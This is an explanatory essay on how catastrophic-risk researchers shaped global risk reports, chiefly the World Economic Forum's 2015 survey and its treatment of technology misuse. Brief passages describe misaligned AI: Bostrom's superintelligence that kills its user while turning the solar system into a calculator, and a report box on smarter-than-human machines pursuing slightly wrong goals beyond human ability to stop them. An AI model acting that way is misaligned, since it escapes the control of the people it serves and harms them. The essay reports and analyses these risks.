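# How expert risk research informs global risk reports on the misuse of emerging technologies

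## Who studies catastrophic risk and who publishes global risk reports

A global risk report lists the gravest dangers facing the world and often ranks them. Governments, United Nations bodies, insurers, foundations and the World Economic Forum (which runs the yearly Davos meeting of political and business leaders) produce these reports, many of them once a year. *The Risk Landscape Chart*, by the World Academy of Art and Science, catalogues 37 such reports and 11 books. Climate change, cyberattacks, geopolitical conflict and artificial intelligence appear in many of them, but the order differs, and some include dangers that others omit.

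A separate group of people studies the most extreme part of the same subject, disasters that could kill a large part or all of humanity. They work mostly at universities and small institutes. Over the past two decades, some of them have joined the advisory boards of global risk reports, helped design surveys, written passages and reviewed drafts. Their influence is hard to judge from a published ranking, partly because the two groups use the word "risk" for harms of different scales.

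### How bad is "catastrophic"?

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, gave the field its founding definition. A risk is existential if its bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second condition depends on a philosophical view of what humanity should become. For example, one of Bostrom's four classes of existential disaster, the "crunch", is a future in which people live on but never develop into something beyond human, and readers who never hoped for that development may not consider this a disaster. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review that Sundaram and Mani (2025) wrote to inform the United Nations briefing note *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), leaves potential out of its definition. It defines an existential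 risk as one of human extinction or of an irreversible collapse of society worldwide, which a government office can use without first deciding humanity's purpose.

The next most severe category is global catastrophic risk, the risk of a worldwide disaster from which people could recover. Researchers have not agreed on how large such a disaster must be. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 book that popularized the term, suggested ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of losses. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Stockholm non-profit, set the threshold at the deaths of 10% of the world's population. In 2022, Luke Kemp and colleagues raised it to 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. With some eight billion people alive, the highest of these death tolls is about two hundred times the lowest. Sundaram and Mani call the 10% figure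 arbitrary but use it as shorthand for the scale people have in mind. Neither Covid-19 nor the 1918 influenza reached 10%. Covid-19 killed 7 million people, or perhaps 20 million on the upper estimates, and the influenza killed 5.4% of the people then alive on the highest estimate.

Publishers of risk reports usually use a much lower threshold. In the *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum (2026) defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". The definition attaches no number to "significant" and does not require any deaths. A deep worldwide recession would qualify, whereas Bostrom gives a major global recession as an example of what his definition excludes.

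Three more terms come from the study of ordinary disasters. A hazard is something that may do harm, such as a flood, a virus or malicious code. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, use "vulnerability" to mean the features of people and their systems that make them easy to harm. Exposure is the way hazard and vulnerability come into contact. In the textbook formula, risk is hazard multiplied by vulnerability, so a modest hazard in a vulnerable place can matter more than a huge one elsewhere. Sundaram and Mani give volcanoes as an example. Researchers long assumed that only a super-eruption could cause a global catastrophe, until Mani and two colleagues mapped smaller volcanoes close to clusters of shipping lanes and submarine cables. Most entries in a risk ranking, such as "pandemic" or "cyberattack", name a hazard but not the vulnerability or exposure.

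### The research field

Sundaram and Mani, following a history by SJ Beard and Emile Torres, trace the field to physicists such as Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, who feared what their science had made possible. These scientists mainly wanted to warn politicians and the public. Bostrom's paper turned this worry into a research topic, led by philosophers. Money and recruits later came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. More recently, people from other disciplines have focused less on single triggers and more on how failures spread through connected systems.

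Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, former member Anders Sandberg (2024) recalls three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years and about 40 staff at the peak, shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. The institute worked with the insurance industry from early on. An associate set up a network to give insurers scientific advice on risk. Amlin, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), later paid £0.9 million for joint work on whether the industry's reliance on the same few catastrophe models was itself a danger. Toby Ord, one of the institute's philosophers, advised the UN Secretary-General's office and contributed to the UN's 2020 *Human Development Report*. Sandberg warns that his account is not unbiased, and a list of engagements does not show what the advice changed.

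Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, citing "increasing administrative headwinds" in a farewell statement that Tom Ough describes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a similar institute at Cambridge, is still operating. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012. The University of Cambridge writes in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* that they were convinced such dangers needed much more scientific investigation. Sundaram and Mani both work there, so their review is partly an account of the field by its own members.

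The Global Challenges Foundation began in the same year with 500 million Swedish kronor from an investor, according to its page *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is younger and has the closest ties to the UN. According to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, it was founded in Geneva in 2021 to help international bodies reduce global catastrophic risk, and in 2023 it narrowed its work to AI governance. Part of its money came from Open Philanthropy. *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* describes a recommended Open Philanthropy grant of about $1.46 million over two years, listed under risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had also been the Oxford institute's most important funder, providing £13.3 million in 2018 alone.

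Estimates of the whole field's size depend on the search. Sundaram and Mani found 455 items for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk" in Scopus, a database of academic publications, up to 2024. In Web of Science, another such database, they found 244 and 76. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched the open catalogue OpenAlex, using full texts where they could. They found 3,437 documents and kept 1,105 after removing irrelevant ones. They estimate that the field now produces around 150 documents a year, compared with about ten in 2010. Much of the field's work also circulates as think-tank papers, shared drafts and forum posts, which searches of academic databases tend to miss.

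The two counts give similar shares for authors in the United States and Britain, who account for 64.8% of the Scopus publications and around 60% of those in OpenAlex. Authors in other European countries contributed to 38.8% of the Scopus publications, those in South America to 3.4% and those in Africa to 1.1%. These percentages overlap, presumably because a paper with authors in two countries counts for both. Sundaram and Mani's appendix lists centres at Kyoto and Peking universities among the institutions that focus mainly on these risks, so their statement that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on them is slightly too strong. Jehn and colleagues, who include Sundaram, add that about three quarters of the authors are men, and that many of the most prolific work or worked at four organisations.

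A publisher looking for "an expert on catastrophic risk" has a fairly short list of people to choose from, and they lean towards certain subjects. Beard and Hobson, who work in the field themselves, say its focus on hazards from technologies such as AI and biotechnology is arguably disproportionate. They also note that many of their colleagues think those technologies are well worth developing. These researchers know a lot about the misuse of new technology, and they would probably rank it higher as a risk than most other panels would.

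### What publishers want a report for

Researchers and publishers overlap. Sundaram and Mani include the World Economic Forum in their appendix of institutions related to existential and catastrophic risk, and the Global Challenges Foundation both supports projects on these risks and publishes its own risk report. But every publisher has an audience and a purpose, and these largely explain why the lists differ.

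The Forum wants its report to give leaders something to discuss. Saadia Zahidi, the Forum's managing director, called the 2026 edition "an early warning system" in a release that Scoop ran as *Global Risks Report 2026*, and Børge Brende, its president, presented the Davos meeting as the place to understand the risks and build the cooperation needed to address them. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction had a more administrative purpose. It commissioned the review from Sundaram and Mani, together with the International Science Council, because it had to decide which potentially catastrophic hazards fell within its own work.

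Insurers need to know what they may have to pay for, so the CRO Forum, a group of insurers' chief risk officers, identified 29 emerging risks in 2025 that could affect the insurance sector within one to ten years. Human extinction has no obvious place on such a list because it would not lead to insurance claims. The Global Challenges Foundation aims to change global governance, and in its latest report it calls for a "paradigm shift in international cooperation". In the World Academy of Art and Science chart, the top risk is "geoeconomic confrontation" in the World Economic Forum's 2026 ranking, climate change in the rankings from the foundation and the insurer AXA, and political revolution in the United States in the ranking from Eurasia Group, a political consultancy.

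### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Bostrom's paper contains clear examples of misuse, accident and misalignment. Misuse is harm that someone causes on purpose, such as a terrorist's release of a purpose-built "doomsday virus". An accident is harm that nobody intended. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice instead created a mousepox strain that killed all the unvaccinated animals and half of the vaccinated ones. Misalignment is harm from an AI system that pursues the wrong goal. In his example, a superintelligent machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked.

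These cases are clearly different, but they are hard to keep separate in a list of risks. Bostrom put the terrorist and the mousepox under one heading, "genetically engineered biological agent". He had some reason to, because the Australian team published its results openly and he worried that a similar alteration would make human smallpox deadlier. Specialists call such work dual-use because the same knowledge serves good and harmful ends. Bostrom also used the phrase "accidental misuse" for runaway nanomachines, which is a contradiction under the definition above. He argued that the distinction can blur in practice too, since governments deliberately build nuclear arsenals and keep them on high alert, which makes an accidental war possible.

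A second reason for the mixing is that most definitions in the field go by the size of the disaster, whatever started it. Under the usual working definition of a global catastrophic biological risk, the agent may have emerged naturally, escaped from a laboratory or come from an attacker. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 likewise refers to "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. Grouping these causes together is sensible for people planning the response. Sundaram and Mani expect that health authorities would handle a deliberately caused human pandemic in largely the same way as a natural one.

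It is much less helpful for people planning prevention. The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing such weapons, and Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges them to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, but neither has much bearing on a pest-control experiment gone wrong. A report with a single line for "artificial intelligence" has the same problem. Respondents who score it highly may be thinking of criminals, faulty products or machines beyond human control, and nobody can tell afterwards how many had each in mind.

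### The list, the scores and the text

Bostrom alone chose the dangers in his paper, ranked the sudden ones roughly by probability and wrote the explanations. Publishers of global risk reports usually divide these tasks among different people, so an expert who contributes to one may not contribute to the others.

Specialists can help choose the risks that a global risk report lists, score those risks, or work on the text. Drawing up the list comes first, and it involves deciding what counts as a single risk, what to call it and what to leave off. An adviser at this stage can get engineered pandemics listed separately or AI divided into two risks, which matters because respondents cannot score a risk that is not listed. The scores come from survey respondents or panel members. In a survey of 900 people using a seven-point scale, one specialist can shift the average by less than a hundredth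 of a point. A specialist may also write or correct several pages on biological weapons in a report whose respondents put biological weapons near the bottom. Readers can rarely tell from a name in the acknowledgements which of these things the person did.

The way a publisher collects judgements also matters a great deal. In a risk perception survey, a broad group of people rate how likely or how severe they think each listed risk is, typically once and without conferring, and the organisers average the answers. The Forum asks more than 900 experts from business, government, academia and civil society. AXA polls about 3,600 experts and 23,000 members of the public. Such a survey measures opinion well if the sample is good, but most respondents are judging most of the risks from outside their own field.

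Structured expert elicitation uses fewer people and more steps. In a common form, experts answer in private, see the others' answers and reasons, discuss the differences and answer again. The organisers then combine the final figures by a fixed rule. In *Existential risk*, the University of Cambridge says the method is meant to consult experts where the data are too thin for a forecast, while controlling for their biases. It credits the method with producing *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on security threats from AI. A horizon scan uses the same kind of procedure to find new threats, so it can produce the list of risks as well as their scores. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one with 92 experts in 2024 and identified 40 risks. The rounds help to expose weak reasoning, but critics question what a probability means for an event that nobody has ever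 seen.

An evidence synthesis may contain no scores. Researchers read the published work and write down what it supports and how certain the findings are, and outside experts take part as co-authors and reviewers. Sundaram and Mani's review is a small example. They compare the competing definitions and report that none is generally accepted. A synthesis is only as good as the literature it draws on, and the literature on global catastrophes is young, has few past cases to study, and comes largely from two countries.

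## The World Economic Forum's 2015 report on misuse of technologies

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2015*, the tenth edition of its yearly report, included "massive and widespread misuse of technologies" among its 28 risks. Its examples were 3D printing, artificial intelligence, geo-engineering (deliberate changes to the Earth's climate) and synthetic biology (building organisms from designed DNA). The category, which the Forum later renamed, seems to have been new that year. A chart comparing technological risks in 2014 and 2015 leaves out risks introduced in 2015, according to its note, and it includes cyberattacks, data fraud and the breakdown of information networks but not misuse.

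An appendix defines every risk, but its definition of misuse repeats the four examples and adds only that the misuse causes "human, environmental and economic damage". Respondents could not tell from it whether to count a laboratory leak, or an AI system that pursued the wrong goal. The phrase "massive and widespread" also fits badly with an example elsewhere in the report, in which a lone attacker misuses the technology once and a virus then spreads by itself.

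Such an attack could also fit under several other entries on the list. The Forum counted biological weapons under "weapons of mass destruction", and listed large-scale terrorist attacks and the rapid spread of infectious diseases separately. *World Economic Forum highlights risks of emerging technologies* (Maynard, 2015) notes that infectious diseases and weapons of mass destruction both ranked in the top three for impact. Some respondents who ranked them there may have been thinking of engineered viruses, although with Ebola in the news, most probably had natural disease in mind.

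Misuse of technologies ranked outside the top ten for both likelihood and impact. The Forum plotted its position on a chart but did not print the scores. Interstate conflict ranked first for likelihood and water crises ranked first for impact. Each of the three other technological risks appeared in one of the two top tens.

### Researchers in the acknowledgements

Anders Sandberg, then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had a larger role in the report than any other catastrophic-risk researcher. He sat on the Advisory Board, which the Forum had just created to advise on the report's method and content, and the acknowledgements credit him with the box on synthetic biology. The board had 18 members, among them the economist Nouriel Roubini and the German defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen. With the board's input, the Forum revised its methodology and its definition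 of a global risk. It also relabelled some risks and moved others, such as income disparity, to a separate list of trends. Sandberg could therefore have influenced the list in the year that misuse appeared on it, but the acknowledgements do not show who proposed the category.

The four examples closely resemble the technologies covered in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief on synthetic biology, geoengineering, artificial intelligence and "distributed manufacturing", of which 3D printing is an early form. The brief, whose seven authors included Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord but not Sandberg, recommended that governments include such technologies in their risk registers. It is dated September 2014, after the Forum had begun its survey in mid-July, so the resemblance does not show that the Forum took its category from Oxford. Bostrom, Ord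 or their co-authors may have shared their ideas earlier, or both groups may have picked technologies that many people were discussing at the time.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Bernhard Petermeier of the Forum's staff contributed the box on AI. Russell was also one of about 45 people who took part in interviews and group calls for the report, along with Martin Rees, a founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Milan Ćirković, Bostrom's co-editor. The acknowledgements do not link Rees or Ćirković to any passage. In the technology chapter, the World Economic Forum wrote that international agreement took 60 years for biological weapons and 80 for chemical weapons, citing an interview with Russell on 12 November 2014 in an endnote.

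Jaan Tallinn, another founder of the Cambridge centre, belonged to the Forum's Global Agenda Council on Risk & Resilience, a 20-member advisory group that also included bankers and specialists in disaster relief. William Sutherland, a Cambridge conservation biologist known for horizon scans, was one of nine participants in a workshop on the report's new methodology. The Forum thanked the members of both groups but did not describe their contributions.

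Catastrophic-risk researchers were a small minority in each of these groups. Their clearest contribution is to the text, where Sandberg and Russell each have a named box. Sandberg's seat on the board may also have given them some influence over the list. Nothing suggests that they influenced the scores except through their own survey answers, if they filled in the survey.

### How 896 people ranked the risks

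The scores came from the Global Risks Perception Survey, which the Forum ran among its contacts in business, government, universities and other organisations from mid-July to the end of September 2014. The Forum received 1,120 responses and dropped those less than half complete, leaving 896. Of these, 43% came from people who had also taken part the year before. The methodology appendix does not give the number of people invited, so readers cannot calculate a response rate.

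Of the respondents, 41.5% came from business, 18% from academia, 15.3% from non-governmental organisations and 8% from government. Asked about their expertise, 41.3% named economics and 16.2% technology. The technology group was therefore about 140 people, and presumably far fewer of them knew much about synthetic biology, since "technology" covers many fields. Nearly three quarters of all respondents were men, and 55% were based in Europe or North America.

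Respondents rated how likely each risk was to occur within ten years, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). They then rated its global impact if it did occur, from 1 (low) to 7 (high). They could also choose "don't know". If someone rated only the likelihood or only the impact of a risk, the Forum discarded that rating. It then took a simple average:

likelihoodᵢ = (1 / Nᵢ) × (likelihoodᵢ,₁ + likelihoodᵢ,₂ + … )

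Here *i* is the risk, Nᵢ is the number of people who rated both its likelihood and its impact, and each term in the second bracket is one person's score. The formula for impact is the same. All scores have equal weight, so a banker's rating of synthetic biology counts as much as a virologist's. Respondents can also choose "don't know" instead of giving a rating.

Specialists could noticeably change a risk's average score if enough of them agreed. Suppose, for illustration, that the 16% of respondents with technology expertise all gave misuse an impact of 6 and everyone else gave it 4. The average would be 0.16 × 6 + 0.84 × 4 = 4.32, about a third of a point above the non-specialists' average. That difference would matter because the risks' averages were close together (on the Forum's chart, the likelihoods of all 28 risks fell between about 3.5 and 5.5). But it would require some 140 people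 to give the same high score. If a dozen catastrophic-risk researchers gave a 7 and the other 884 respondents gave a 4, the average would rise by only 0.04.

The impact scale also stopped at 7, which the Forum described as "massive and devastating impacts". That description could apply to a severe regional water shortage as well as to human extinction, so someone who believed that an engineered virus might kill everybody could not give it a higher score than someone else might give the shortage.

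The Future of Humanity Institute used a method with no such ceiling in its brief, so the size of the disaster has the most influence on the result. The institute started from world output of $70 trillion a year and discounted future income at 3% a year, which valued all future output at more than $2,000 trillion in today's money. It then assumed a 10% chance of a technological catastrophe during the century, or 0.1% a year, that would destroy a tenth of that value. The expected loss is $2,000 trillion × 0.1 × 0.001, or $200 billion a year, which the institute presented as the minimum value of protection. The weakest input is the 10%, which came from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks. They are likely to be more worried than most people, and the expected loss is directly proportional to their estimate.

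Recent news probably influenced the Forum's ranking as well. Russia had taken Crimea in March 2014, and the group Islamic State was seizing territory in Iraq and Syria. The Forum itself raised this problem, which it called the "availability heuristic", the tendency to judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. To test for it, the Forum also asked respondents to pick the five risks that most concerned them over 18 months and over ten years. War, state collapse and terrorism were prominent in the short-term answers, and water crises, food crises and failure to adapt to climate change in the long-term ones. Misuse of technology had no comparable event in the headlines, but it was not at the top of the long-term answers either.

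The same report includes a second survey, which did not offer misuse of technologies as an option. More than 13,000 executives in 144 economies chose the risks to doing business in their country that worried them most, from a list of 19 that the Forum had drawn up before it revised its main list. The 19 included cyberattacks and data theft. Fiscal crises came first in 93 of the economies.

### Measuring the links between risks

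The main survey also asked which risks were most strongly connected. Each respondent was to name between three and six pairs. With 28 risks there are 378 possible pairs, and nobody named 122 of them. For the rest, the Forum calculated a strength between 0 and 1:

link strengthᵢⱼ = √(times respondents named the pair *i* and *j* / times they named the most popular pair)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that respondents named one pair 50 times and the most popular pair 200 times. The first pair scores √(50/200) = √0.25 = 0.5, where without the square root it would score 0.25. A pair that only two people named would score 0.1 instead of 0.01. The Forum took the root because a few pairs were very popular and most of the others would otherwise have been nearly invisible on its map. Line thickness therefore exaggerates how many people named the less popular pairs. It also measures agreement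 among respondents that two risks are connected, not how strongly one causes the other.

The Forum used these maps to explain its choice of subjects. Its press release *International Conflict Tops List of Global Risks in 2015* (2015) presented emerging technologies as one of three topics that came out of the interconnections. A risk outside both top tens could therefore still receive a chapter. The chapter on emerging technologies mentioned only one link, between technological risks and man-made environmental catastrophes, a category whose examples were oil spills and radioactive contamination. Respondents who drew this link may have been thinking more of accidents than of attacks.

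Outside researchers have tested how much information the Forum's scores contain. Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network*, used them in a model in which each risk is either active or inactive and can set off others. They assumed that crowds are often good at judging which of two risks is likelier but less good at absolute probabilities. So they rescaled each likelihood score to a number L between 0 and 1, and converted it into the chance that the risk starts by itself in one time step:

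p = 1 − (1 − L)^α

They used historical events to estimate α and two similar parameters for how risks spread and how long they last. If L is 0.5 and α is 0.1 (again invented), p is about 7%, so a middling score can correspond to quite a small probability.

Niu and colleagues also describe an earlier study that compared this model with 60 alternatives, using the Forum's 2013 list. The model did better than a version that ignored the likelihood scores, which suggests that the scores contained useful information. It also did better than one version that treated the scores as probabilities and another that gave more weight to links that more experts had named. These results give moderate support to the survey's scores, at least for risks such as financial crises and extreme weather, which have happened often enough to fit a model. They give much less reason to trust the scores for the misuse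 of synthetic biology or advanced AI, because there is little comparable history.

### What the technology chapter warned about

Respondents had finished the survey months before the Forum published the report in January 2015, so the chapter on emerging technologies could not have influenced their scores. The chapter is six pages long and includes boxes on synthetic biology, AI and gene drives (a method of spreading a chosen gene through a wild population). It has no box on 3D printing or geo-engineering, although the definition of misuse includes both.

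The main text divides the dangers into foreseen and unforeseen ones. The foreseen dangers include deliberate harms, such as hacking and biological warfare, and accidents, such as leaks of dangerous substances from laboratories. The unforeseen dangers come from technologies that create fundamentally new capabilities, and the Forum named synthetic biology and AI as such technologies. It then wrote that "some of these risks could be existential", meaning they could endanger the future of human life, and cited a 2009 essay by Bostrom on superintelligence. The Forum's explanation of "existential" is simpler than Bostrom's own definition.

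Sandberg's box on synthetic biology comes closest to the listed risk. It covers several harms well short of catastrophe, including morphine-making yeast and cheap synthetic substitutes that could ruin farmers who depend on a single export crop. According to the box, analysts were most concerned about an organism causing harm in nature "whether by error or terror". Synthetic biology needs no large facilities or easily tracked materials, and a DNA sequence is hard to withdraw once it is online. These features lead to the box's most extreme case, in which a single person makes a virus "as deadly as Ebola and as contagious as flu".

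The box describes that case as conceivable "one day" but gives no probability or source for it. Its evidence on weak regulation is more concrete. In 2013 the Glowing Plants project raised money from the public and promised to distribute 600,000 seeds of a genetically modified luminous plant. No regulator had to approve this, because the rules depended on the method used to insert the genes. Existing regulation was written on the assumption that large companies and universities would do such work, and amateurs were writing their own voluntary codes of practice. This evidence shows that somebody could release a modified organism on a large scale without oversight, but not that an amateur could make a pandemic virus.

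Marie-Valentine Florin of the International Risk Governance Council contributed the box on gene drives, which is about accidents. The fear is that a drive meant to wipe out malaria-carrying mosquitoes or remove an invasive species could damage other organisms as its effects spread through connected ecosystems. The rules again fit badly, because American policy on dual-use research and a set of international export guidelines both relied on lists of dangerous bacteria and viruses, which would not cover a modified mosquito.

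The chapter also drew on work outside catastrophic-risk research. Several endnotes cite Wendell Wallach, who had written on the ethics and governance of robotics. About a week after publication, Maynard wrote that specialists in emerging technologies had been working on these governance problems for well over a decade, with nanotechnology as a leading example. He welcomed the report for drawing attention to the problems. Much of the chapter is about whom to regulate and when, and could probably have been written in much the same way without anyone from the Future of Humanity Institute. The sentence about existential risk and the passage on smarter-than-human AI seem less likely to have appeared without catastrophic-risk research.

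### An AI box about the wrong goals

Petermeier and Russell's box on AI describes one catastrophe, which is a case of misalignment rather than misuse. They worried that people might build smarter-than-human machines with goals slightly different from those the inventors intended, and then be unable to stop them from using all available resources to pursue those goals. They wrote that AI was unlikely to become suddenly conscious and malicious.

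The rest of the box is mostly about other unintended effects. AI might replace workers faster than they could retrain, self-driving cars would have to weigh injuries to passengers against injuries to pedestrians, and trading programs could make millions of decisions before a person noticed. (The box dates one such trading disaster, at the firm Knight Capital, to May 2012, but the Reuters story it cites is from 1 August.) Autonomous weapons are the closest topic to deliberate harm, but the discussion is mainly about who would be responsible if they broke international law. The box does not discuss criminals or terrorists who use AI.

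A reader who turned from the ranking to the box to learn why the Forum listed AI misuse would therefore find an explanation of misalignment instead. Misalignment also had no entry of its own on the list, so respondents who feared it had to either record it under misuse, despite the name, or leave it out.

The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose advisers included Bostrom and Russell, welcomed the report on its website and wrote that the passage on AI backed up what the two had been saying. The passage was not independent confirmation, because Russell was one of the two contributors to the box, which quotes him in the third person as an authority and cites Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the danger of catastrophe. The Forum gave these researchers' view a much larger audience, and its staff evidently found it credible enough to print.

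### Tracing a forecast to its source

The box also reports that, in a recent survey, the most-cited living AI scientists expected human-level AI in the second half of the century "if not sooner", and AI substantially smarter than humans a few years or decades later. Müller and Bostrom conducted the survey and published it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), though the results were already available in 2014. Both were at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Sandberg and Ord had helped word the questions.

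Müller and Bostrom sent a short online questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. To avoid arguments about the meaning of "human-level", they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as AI able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

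| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 19% |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 21% |
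| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 31% |

The claim about "the most-cited living AI scientists" thus rests on answers from 29 people. Their median year for a 50% chance of machines reaching the first level was 2050, and for a 90% chance it was 2070, so "the latter half of this century, if not sooner" is a fair but cautious summary. The second part of the claim is less accurate. This group gave a median probability of only 50% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching the first level, yet the box presents this as something they expected. The higher figure of 75% comes from all four groups combined.

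The combined figures depend heavily on who replied. About two thirds of the responses came from the first two groups, who had attended conferences that Müller, or Müller and Bostrom, had organised. People at the second set of conferences were committed to pursuing general AI, and they gave the earliest dates and had the highest response rate. The two conference groups were also much more pessimistic about the outcome than the two more technical groups. The box does not mention that the most-cited authors gave a 60% probability to a good or extremely good result.

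People who thought the question foolish may have declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check for this effect, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two were from the most-cited group, and both gave earlier dates than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three answers were too few to settle the matter. The Forum's page left out their caveat that the survey aimed to gauge perceptions and that its results were not well-founded predictions.

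This forecast also covers a different period from the survey behind the ranking. The Forum asked experts about the next ten years, while the AI box put human-level AI several decades away. An expert who accepted everything in the box, including the danger of catastrophe, would therefore still have had good reason to give misuse a low likelihood.

As of December 2026, an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050 seems a late forecast, and the Forum's "latter half of this century" seems later still. The median respondent had given a 10% chance that such intelligence would arrive by 2022, and it did not, as one would expect from a 10% forecast. Progress since then has been very fast. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October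 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is still short of a typical professional, and the index covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer, so Müller and Bostrom's definition is not yet met.

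## How the Forum's survey has ranked technology risks since 2016

The Forum dropped the word "misuse" from its list after one edition. An article on the next year's report, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks* (2016), calls the entry "adverse consequences of technological advances". In *The Global Risks Report 2017*, the World Economic Forum (2017) defined these consequences as "intended or unintended" and gave AI, geo-engineering and synthetic biology as examples, but no longer 3D printing. The Forum probably used the same definition in 2016, because it wrote that its only change to the list for 2017 was to add one risk.

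The word "unintended" made it clear that the list covered accidents and misaligned AI, which had been unclear in 2015. But readers could no longer tell from the scores how much people worried about deliberate harm, and the Forum has not restored a separate entry for it.

Many respondents were probably thinking about jobs. The Oxford Martin School's *The Global Risks Report 2018* (2018) reports that respondents that year linked technological advances with high unemployment more often than any other pair of risks. A worker can lose a job to a machine that does exactly what its buyer wanted, which is neither misuse nor an accident.

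In 2021 the Forum used a longer definition, which the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP) quotes in *World Economic Forum Pandemic Is One Risk Among Many*. This definition added brain-computer interfaces and quantum computing, and replaced synthetic biology with the broader "biotechnology". Between the 2022 and 2025 editions, the Forum split the entry into "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" and "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", which covers the rest. Both definitions still include intended and unintended harm.

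As in 2015, an engineered pandemic fits under several entries in the 2026 list: frontier technologies, biological weapons or hazards, infectious diseases (defined to include man-made pathogens), and AI if the attacker used it to design the virus. None of the four scores measures concern about engineered pandemics alone.

### Why the ranks do not form a series

| Edition | Entry | What respondents judged | Result |
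|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Misuse of technologies | Likelihood and impact, both 1–7 | Outside both top tens |
| 2016 | Adverse consequences of technological advances | Likelihood and impact | Outside both top fives |
| 2017 | Same | Likelihood 1–7, impact 1–5 | Outside both top fives |
| 2018 | Same | Likelihood and impact, both 1–5 | Part of the most-named link between risks |
| 2021 | Adverse outcomes of technological advances | Threats five to ten years away | Among the four leading threats |
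| 2022 | Same entry, shortened to "adverse tech advances" | Threats five to ten years away | 8th |
| 2022 | Same | Most severe risks over ten years | Outside the top ten |
| 2025 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | Severity over ten years | 6th |
| 2026 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | Severity over two and ten years | 30th and 5th |
| 2026 | Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | Severity over two and ten years | 33rd and 25th |

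Technology's apparent rise in the table from obscurity to fifth place is hard to interpret because most of the rows measure different things. The list of risks grew from 28 in 2015 to 29 in 2016, as PreventionWeb's *Global risks report 2016* (2016) records, and then to 30 in 2017 and 33 today. The technology entry has also changed, with some scores covering AI alone and others covering AI, biotechnology and geo-engineering together.

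The survey's scales also changed. Specialists in survey methods and risk perception reviewed the questionnaire for the 2017 edition. The Forum then attached a probability to each point of the likelihood scale, from below 5% for a score of 1 to above 95% for a score of 7. It also replaced the impact scale with five named levels, from "minimal" to "catastrophic", and warned readers not to compare the new impact scores with earlier ones. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2018* (2018) shows that the likelihood scale also had five points a year later.

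The Forum said it made the 2017 change because the old impact scale was abstract and "subject to interpretation and thus bias". The current severity scale again runs from 1 to 7, with only the ends labelled, as low and high severity, so the same criticism applies to it.

The loss of a separate likelihood score matters more. In the current survey, respondents estimate the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk in a single number. Suppose two people agree that an engineered pandemic is improbable but would be devastating. One might give it a 7 because of the damage, and the other a 2 because it will probably not happen. In 2015, both could have given it a low score for likelihood and a high one for impact.

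The 2022 edition shows that technology's ranking can vary with the survey question, even within one year. Technology came eighth in a list of threats five to ten years away, according to Diplomatic Courier's *World Economic Forum Global Risks Report 2022 Highlights Foresights*. It is not among the ten most severe risks over the next ten years listed in Wallace's *World Economic Forum reveals top risks of 2022*. For the second list, the Forum asked respondents to "identify the most severe risks", according to SWFI's *3.7% of WEF Risk Survey Respondents are Optimistic About the Outlook* (2022).

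GARP reports that the 2021 results listed threats five to ten years away under the heading "existential threats", and that technology, weapons of mass destruction, state collapse and biodiversity loss led the list. Catastrophic-risk researchers use "existential" in a narrower sense that excludes state collapse, so the label does not mean that respondents expected technology to end civilisation.

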